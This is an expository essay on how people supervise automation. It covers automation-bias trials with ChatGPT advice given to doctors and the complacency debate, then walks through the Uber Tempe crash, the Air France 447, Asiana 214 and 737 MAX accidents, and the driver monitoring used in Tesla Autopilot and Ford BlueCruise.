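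Reviewers who did not know each doctor's group scored the reasoning against a rubric. Doctors averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The average covers all six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger effect on those who did.

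However, the trial had no group working without AI. Some of the gap must come from one group having good advice that the other lacked, and would exist even if every doctor had ignored the errors. Skitka's experiment could separate this effect from the harm of following bad advice because half of the students had no aid. The trial shows that doctors fail to correct many wrong recommendations, but not how much worse they do with those recommendations than they would have done alone.

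In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

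This is promising, but the rating may have worked by telling doctors which answers were wrong, without making them better at checking. If so, the doctors were relying on three more models and could miss any error that all of them shared. Both trials also put errors in half the cases. If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, doctors would have more reason to trust the advice and less practice in catching mistakes, so these trials may understate the share of errors doctors would miss in ordinary use.

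### Is complacency an explanation?

*Human Factors and Folk Models* (Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, 2004) argues that complacency is a "folk model", a term that seems to explain an event because everyone recognises it, but only relabels what happened. An operator who misses a failure is called complacent, and the miss is then explained by their complacency. Nobody has broken the concept down into parts that researchers can measure, so no evidence could show that it is wrong. It also directs attention to the operator's character and away from the design of the job. The word appears, for instance, in the official findings on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, although those findings also blamed the company.

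Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more precise objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A supervisor with several tasks cannot watch everything all the time, and should look less often at things that rarely go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. So a missed failure does not prove complacency, and neither does a low detection rate like the 33% in the 1993 experiment. To prove it, researchers must show that people looked less often than they should have.

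A simple calculation shows why this matters. A look is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the look catches a failure in time, L is the loss that this prevents, and c is the cost of taking attention away from other work. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and the supervisor has one minute to correct the fault. A look at a random moment then has a chance of 1 in 60,000 of catching it. If a missed fault costs £300, each look is worth half a penny, and a busy person is right not to bother. If it costs £3 million, each look is worth £50. The same habits could be sensible for someone minding an office printer and reckless for a driver.

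*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. According to the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the simple rule above and shows how much the result depends on the costs a modeller includes. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their misses, one would expect their efficiency to fall.

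Defenders of the concept can accept much of this. Parasuraman and Manzey count a miss as complacency only if the person checked less than some standard and performance visibly suffered as a result. The concept is also falsifiable. It predicts more misses when people have competing tasks and when the machine's performance is steady, and the 1993 experiment found both effects. Designers control both conditions, and neither is a flaw in the operator's character.

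The argument that it is rational to check rarely also does not settle whose interests count. A supervisor who checks less often saves their own effort, but the person harmed may be a pedestrian or a patient. Even supervisors who weigh everyone's interests correctly may be useless as a backup. If the best use of their attention is one look every ten minutes and a failure becomes irreversible in ten seconds, they will catch almost no failures in time, even though they have done nothing wrong. It would be unfair to blame them, and it would also be misleading to tell the public that a human is keeping the system safe.

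To tell whether people check too little, researchers have to measure the checking itself. They could track people's eyes or log which readings they open, and compare this with a rate calculated beforehand from the failure rate, the potential loss, the time available and the effort of looking. They could then change the failure rate or the stakes and see whether people adjust. People who still check rarely when they know a miss would be disastrous are complacent, even if they happen to catch the fault. Researchers would also need to test whether people noticed what a reading showed, since they can look at it without taking it in. For example, when someone approves an AI agent's commands, a log can show whether they opened a file that a command would delete, but researchers would have to ask about its contents to find out whether the person read it.

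## The Uber crash in Tempe and the task of its safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself using Uber's experimental software. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as its safety driver. Companies that test self-driving cars employ safety drivers to take over when the software fails. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but until the software was ready, its operators had to supervise it throughout, as a Level 2 driver does.

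Investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and a camera pointed at the driver's seat. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
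| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to "other" and predicts she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
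| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Steers left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the car did not brake

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it kept those positions only while the object's label stayed the same. Each time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with no history and usually predicted that she would stay still. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along her traffic lane. Its predictions therefore alternated between a stationary object and one moving alongside the car, neither of which would cross the car's path.

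Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

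The software recognised an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or a very abrupt change in braking. It then withheld braking for one second, which gave it time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. If it could only make the collision less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually.

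Like Ford with BlueCruise, Uber reduced false alarms by leaving the driver to handle some real emergencies, but she had almost no time to do so. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had warned her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, even a warning at the start of the one-second delay would have come too late.

### How the operator became the main safeguard

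The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from the two systems. These were real engineering problems, but Uber did not fully replace the safeguards it switched off.

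Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations the car missed her without the driver's help, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

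Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot a hazard or notice if the driver stopped watching.

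Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked on its operators remotely. Managers said they reviewed the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

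The job gave Vasquez little to do. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake while the car drove the same 11.2-mile loop. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

### Could an attentive driver have prevented the death?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her more slowly. When the software first detected her, the car was still on a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from Herzberg, as she was entering the lane to its left. An attentive driver would normally have been looking in her direction by then.

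By the NTSB's calculation, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking, so a driver had 1.9 seconds after leaving the curve to start. This probably understates the margin, because a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at a steady speed. At about 66 feet per second and 0.92 g, the stopping distance is

66² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 74 feet

which leaves 169 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, in which to notice Herzberg and react. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the true figure is a little lower. A driver who reacted half a second too late to stop would still have slowed to about 30 mph, and Herzberg would have had slightly longer to get clear.

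Whether 2.6 seconds was enough depends on when a driver could have seen her. She becomes visible on the car's forward video only about two seconds before impact, and most drivers who saw no better than the camera would have hit her. But investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving towards a colleague with a bicycle saw the colleague from 637 feet away. The test made this easier than it would normally be, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew there was someone to look for.

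In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a consultant and expert witness, rejects the NTSB's conclusion. He argues that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, because she wore dark clothes, approached from the side and crossed where nobody expected a pedestrian. He adds that supervising automation slows people further, and concludes that the operator looking away "had no effect on the outcome".

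Green's doubts about a full stop are reasonable, but his conclusion goes too far. Volvo's simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and usually missed Herzberg. A driver who had been watching the road since the curve could have spent more than two seconds working out what they were seeing and still braked by then. Vasquez had about one second in total, so watching the road would have greatly improved Herzberg's chances, though it would not have guaranteed her survival.

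### Distraction, complacency, fatigue or the company

Vasquez's phone is the most obvious explanation. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's log shows no activity in the last 19 minutes. Green reports that she said she was using a work messaging app. The phone was out of the camera's view, but what she was looking at made little difference to Herzberg's chances, since her eyes were off the road either way.

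Vigilance loss explains the crash less well. Mackworth's observers missed signals even though they kept watching the clock, but Vasquez was not watching the road. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes after she reached public roads, on the same stretch where the car later hit Herzberg. If her attention had simply worn down over the shift, her longest look away would probably have come later. The NTSB also found no evidence of fatigue. Boredom may still have made the phone more tempting.

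Complacency explains why looking away might have felt safe. Vasquez had a competing activity and a car that had driven her round the loop dozens of times without a serious problem. People missed failures under similar conditions in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The car's silence may also have reassured her, because it had warned her earlier in the trip when she needed to take over. Uber's requirement provides the standard of adequate checking that Moray and Inagaki call for, and she checked far less than it required.

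But the same facts would fit someone who used her phone at the wheel whatever she was driving. To distinguish the two explanations, investigators would need to know whether she looked away less on her early laps, or when she drove the car herself. Uber's cabin cameras could have recorded this. Another 18 operators were caught using phones, which suggests that the job encouraged the habit, although Uber reviewed too little video to establish how common it was.

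Uber's decisions explain why one person's inattention was enough to kill Herzberg. If the Volvo's emergency braking had been on, she would probably have lived even with Vasquez looking down. A second person in the car might have seen her, or told Vasquez to put the phone away. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused the company of complacency too, and thought it had removed the second operator partly because testing was going so well.

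### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate ways to deal with their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture
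- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Green finds this ranking astonishing, because the NTSB says that people are very poor at monitoring automation and that Uber did too little about it. He suspects that investigators picked the last person who could have prevented the crash. Uber had far more time and resources to prevent it, and had made its choices deliberately over months. He also points out that if being last is the test, Herzberg's own action and the software's failure came just as late. The NTSB does not name the software's failure to recognise Herzberg in its statement of cause, although it criticises that failure at length elsewhere.

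The NTSB does not assign blame, and its severe findings against Uber show that the company created the conditions for the crash. But people remember the "probable cause", which here names the operator, whom prosecutors later charged. Green's alternative has a problem too, because Vasquez knew the rule against phones and broke it for most of the drive. The NTSB's ranking of causes is least useful as a guide to prevention, since Uber already prohibited operators from using phones and the changes most likely to have saved Herzberg were all under the company's control.

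### What test programmes changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

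Uber also moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and let the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new low speeds, but this doesn't show how the change would have worked at 45 mph.

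Regulators responded unevenly. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. Its permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one and used two operators. Arizona still had no such requirements in late 2019, so another company could have tested there as Uber had. The NTSB urged Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive operators before allowing testing, and asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary.

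Some robotaxi services have since stopped using safety drivers. In 2019, Waymo held California's only permit to test with nobody in the car and had not yet used it, but by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without an employee on board. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat, which has no brake pedal or steering wheel. The monitor may be able to stop a car that is stuck or driving erratically, but would be poorly placed to prevent a collision with a pedestrian two seconds away. To judge how much protection these monitors add, outsiders would need to know how often they look away and how quickly they can stop the car.

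## Pilots who no longer know what the automation is doing

Uber's operator missed Herzberg because she was looking away from the road. Airline pilots have crashed while their instruments showed that something was wrong. Some did not look at the right instrument in time. Others noticed a warning or a strange reading but misunderstood what the aircraft was doing or what its automation would do next.

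### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop supervisor

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided situation awareness into three levels. At the first, people perceive the relevant facts, such as an airspeed of 110 knots. At the second, they understand what the facts mean, for example that 110 knots is too slow for this approach. At the third, they predict what will happen next, for example that the aircraft will land short of the runway unless somebody adds power. A pilot who reads the airspeed correctly may still not realize that the aircraft is too slow or will land short.

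If investigators inferred "loss of situation awareness" only from the crash itself, the term would explain little, which is also Dekker and Hollnagel's view of complacency. Endsley therefore measured situation awareness separately by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the displays, and asking people what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

Supervisors are out of the loop when they lose situation awareness because a machine does the work. In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions themselves, share them with an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules), or leave them entirely to it. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to make the next one. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood the situation less well.

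Endsley and Kiris concluded that people understand less when they passively receive decisions than when they work them out. If so, a clearer display would solve only part of the problem. A follow-up experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people did best in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions, but recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out some of them themselves. Both studies used short laboratory tasks, so they don't show how much understanding a pilot with thousands of hours of experience would lose.

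### Modes and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same instruction. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, one possible explanation is that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 850 feet per minute.

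Pilots have mode confusion when they are wrong about which mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do. A pilot who acts on that false belief makes a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines this as doing something that would be right if the device were in a different mode. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its supervisor did not expect. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what it is doing, and predicting what it will do.

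In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Nadine Sarter and David Woods surveyed working pilots of the Boeing 737-300 about its flight management system, which can fly a programmed route and control altitude and speed. The survey went to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Two-thirds of those agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised or confused by it may have been more likely to reply.

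In 28 reports, pilots were surprised when the system changed modes without a command from them. For example, if a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that pushed the speed outside its limits, the system could switch to another mode and abruptly change the rate. One crew's aircraft did not start down at the planned point because they had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When they started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

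Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator on an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on airline routes, and six were finishing their training on it. Most handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty. But when asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. The autothrottle controls engine power, and below 64 knots it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back.

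Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that marks the descent path to the runway, which removed the path indicator and the guidance bars from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. People find it hard to notice when something disappears, so removing an indicator is a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

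The experiment partly measured whether pilots could answer questions, and a pilot who answers badly might still do the right thing in an aircraft. The trainer also dated from the early 1990s. Still, the pilots had the most trouble when an unusual event left them little time to work out what the system was doing, which is when a backup matters most.

### Air France 447: a stall that nobody recognised

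On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed, and the controls switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

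The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sounds an alert; speed readings begin to fail | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | Sounds a brief stall warning | The monitoring pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 11 seconds | Climbing | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
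| 31 seconds | Left-hand speed reading is valid again; altitude about 37,000 feet | The monitoring pilot has asked for a descent; the pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough |
| 46 seconds | Stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds | The pilot flying sets full power and pulls the nose up |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Falling at about 10,000 feet per minute; stall warning stops | The captain returns |
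| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | Stall warning returns | The pilot flying has begun to push the nose down |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | |

The crew noticed the problem at once and worked out within 11 seconds that the speed readings were wrong. But they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a known pitch and power. The central warning display listed several consequences of the fault but not its cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

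The BEA cannot be certain, but the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression they "have speed", reduced power to idle, and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have shared a common belief that this type of Airbus could not stall, which was true only while the computers' protection was working. The guidance bars on his display disappeared and came back several times, and at one point they indicated that he should raise the nose while the stall warning was sounding.

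The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying later correctly pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

The crew had less than a minute before the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely. By the time the long stall warning began, the left-hand speed reading had been correct for 15 seconds, so the crew had enough information to recover, had they understood it. The monitoring pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the controls, because each pilot in the Airbus has a separate sidestick.

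The BEA recommended regular practice in flying by hand and recovering from stalls at high altitude, and training exercises that surprise pilots. It also asked regulators to consider a dedicated alert for this type of fault, a visual stall warning, and a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air. It asked them to review why the stall warning stopped at very low speeds and why the guidance bars could contradict it. The accident had exposed a weakness in the safety model, which relied on the crew to control the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. A crew too surprised to control the aircraft could not diagnose the fault either.

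### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that was not controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 291 passengers (NTSB, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, 2014). The day was clear and the runway was in plain view. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain learning to fly the 777, supervised by an instructor in the other seat.

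The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. But that mode flies to the altitude the crew has set, and they had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. According to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, a summary of the accident, this put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controls airspeed.

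The pilot flying thought the autothrottle was still controlling the aircraft's speed. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that both pilots expected it to prevent a dangerous loss of speed and turned their attention elsewhere. AIN, an aviation news service, reports that the instructor probably missed the mode change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further. The display showed the mode and the falling speed, but neither pilot checked them closely enough.

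Following Asiana's routine procedure could have prevented the crash. Pilots were supposed to switch off both flight directors, the systems that drive the guidance bars, before switching the monitoring pilot's back on. With both off, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed, but NTSB slides on the approach show that the two were never off at the same moment. The Boeing manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle, so a crew who followed the procedure might not have known that it protected them.

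At 500 feet, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines at idle. At that rate it was 25 seconds from the ground. The approach no longer met the airline's criteria for a stable landing, so the crew should have climbed away and tried again. The instructor did not call out the low speed until the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots, when the target was 137 knots. He added full power, but jet engines need several seconds to respond.

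The NTSB named the crew's mismanaged descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to climb away among the probable causes. It said the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained adequately, contributed to the accident. It recommended better training on the autothrottle, more hand-flying at Asiana, a review of how the 777 controls speed, and research into alerts that would warn a crew earlier when an aircraft is low and slow.

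### The Boeing 737 MAX: a response that existed on paper

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and in each accident that sensor gave a false reading. If the pilots used the electric trim to raise the nose, MCAS could push it down again five seconds later.

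In their safety analysis, Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots who did not know about MCAS would still recognise the unwanted movement of the tailplane, which tilts the nose. They expected pilots to counter it with an existing procedure that included two cut-off switches. US congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

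On the Lion Air flight, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the pilots had no name for the system pushing the nose down. The captain raised the nose again more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off.

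The Ethiopian pilots had Boeing's bulletin on the problem, issued after the first accident, and they used the cut-off switches. But the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the tailplane by hand, so they restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and they eventually used the cut-off switches and reached their destination. Recovery was therefore possible, and one can argue that better pilots would have survived the crashes. But a safety analysis needs pilots to recover almost every time, and two of the three crews who faced the fault did not.

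The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traced the gap between expected and actual pilot responses to Boeing's testing. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the sensor fault behind it or the accompanying alerts. In a statement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, "We saw in these two accidents that the crews did not react" as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB also criticised the FAA's guidance, which allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

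The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most important would require manufacturers to consider every alert a fault could cause when they predict how pilots will respond, and to change the design if pilots don't respond as predicted. Others called for better methods of testing such predictions with pilots, and for displays that help crews see which failure to deal with first.

### Startle and surprise

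Startle and surprise are different problems, though accident reports often use the words interchangeably. FAA guidance on training pilots to recover from unusual situations describes startle as an automatic reflex to a sudden, intense event, with tensed muscles and a faster heartbeat. Surprise is a mismatch between what a pilot expects and what happens. A loud bang can startle a pilot who knows what caused it, and a silent mode change can surprise a pilot without triggering the reflex.

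Startle mostly slows people down for a few seconds. In laboratory experiments for the FAA, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone found that an unexpected loud noise disrupted people's ability to track a target, mainly in the first few seconds. Wayne Martin and colleagues (2016) had airline pilots fly approaches in a simulator, sometimes with a fire warning and a loud bang just before they had to decide whether to land. Some pilots were slow to begin climbing away. A delay of a few seconds matters much more near the ground than at 35,000 feet.

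Surprise can last much longer, because it ends only when the pilot finds an explanation that fits. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they practised regularly, including a stall. The pilots responded well and similarly to one another when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. In another simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) found that 20 airline pilots had more trouble following the stall-recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had practised the procedure beforehand. Practising a procedure is therefore not enough if pilots always know which emergency is coming.

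Air France 447 probably involved both startle and confusion. The BEA attributed the abrupt first inputs partly to startle, but considered it a poor explanation for why the pilot flying kept the nose up. The crew's failure to find an explanation that fitted the readings could have lasted four minutes, much longer than a reflex could.

### Why flying is still so safe

These accidents are unusual, and aviation shows that people can supervise automation. Autopilots fly most of nearly every airline journey, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. After the Asiana investigation, Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said that "automation has made aviation safer", although he thought the crew had relied on it too much (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

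The accident rate also depends on reliable engines, air traffic control and automatic warnings of high ground, though, so it doesn't show how often crews catch the automation's mistakes. A 1994 NTSB study of 37 major accidents in which crew actions played a part found inadequate monitoring or challenging of errors in 31 of them, but a study of accidents leaves out every flight on which the monitoring worked.

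Before Air France 447, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and those flights ended safely. The BEA found that none of these crews used the emergency manoeuvre for the fault, and that almost all who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. They survived partly because an aircraft in steady cruise stays nearly steady if the pilots do little. Aviation safety therefore depends both on crews diagnosing faults well and on giving them situations they can survive after a poor diagnosis.

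Crews also have advantages that most supervisors lack. Airlines train them on each type of aircraft and test them regularly in simulators. The pilots of Air France 447 had between 2,936 and 10,988 hours of flying experience. Two pilots check each other and have written procedures for normal flight and for most faults they are likely to meet. At cruising altitude they usually have minutes to respond, whereas Vasquez had about one second after she looked up. The driver of a Level 2 car has no simulator training and usually no trained colleague.

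Before Air France 447 crashed, Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the type of airspeed probe fitted to that A330. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident, and had replaced the probes across the fleet by 11 June. That summer it gave crews an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude stall warnings. Some manufacturers and airlines now want to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise, which would remove the second pilot's monitoring in the phase of flight where Air France 447's autopilot disconnected.

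## Drivers who must watch a car that steers itself

A Level 2 driver has to watch continuously while doing very little. A driver steering by hand who reads a message for five seconds drifts towards the next lane and gets a fright. In a Level 2 car, the same five seconds usually pass without incident, which encourages complacency. Even looking at the road may not be enough. In a test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at because they expected the car to deal with it.

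### Autopilot and the steering wheel test

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, originally judged whether drivers were attentive by sensing the small turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in that time. In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, another Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a highway barrier, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone.

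A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can rest one there while playing a game. After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find a better way to check attention and to prevent their systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for. After Mountain View, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring systems, the sensors that judge whether a driver is attentive. SAE International never replied, and by March 2026 NHTSA was still doing research.

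NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent reminders to pay attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the update. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death in an earlier Autopilot crash.

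### Two Fords and three stationary cars

Ford's BlueCruise avoids some of Autopilot's weaknesses. Its hands-free mode works only on highways that Ford has mapped, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes. Yet eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, this time in Philadelphia. As in San Antonio, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

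| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, as recorded | 4 seconds on the console screen, 1 second on the road | On the road throughout |
| Distraction alerts in the last 30 seconds | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
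| Ford driver's condition | No signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol about twice the legal standard |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

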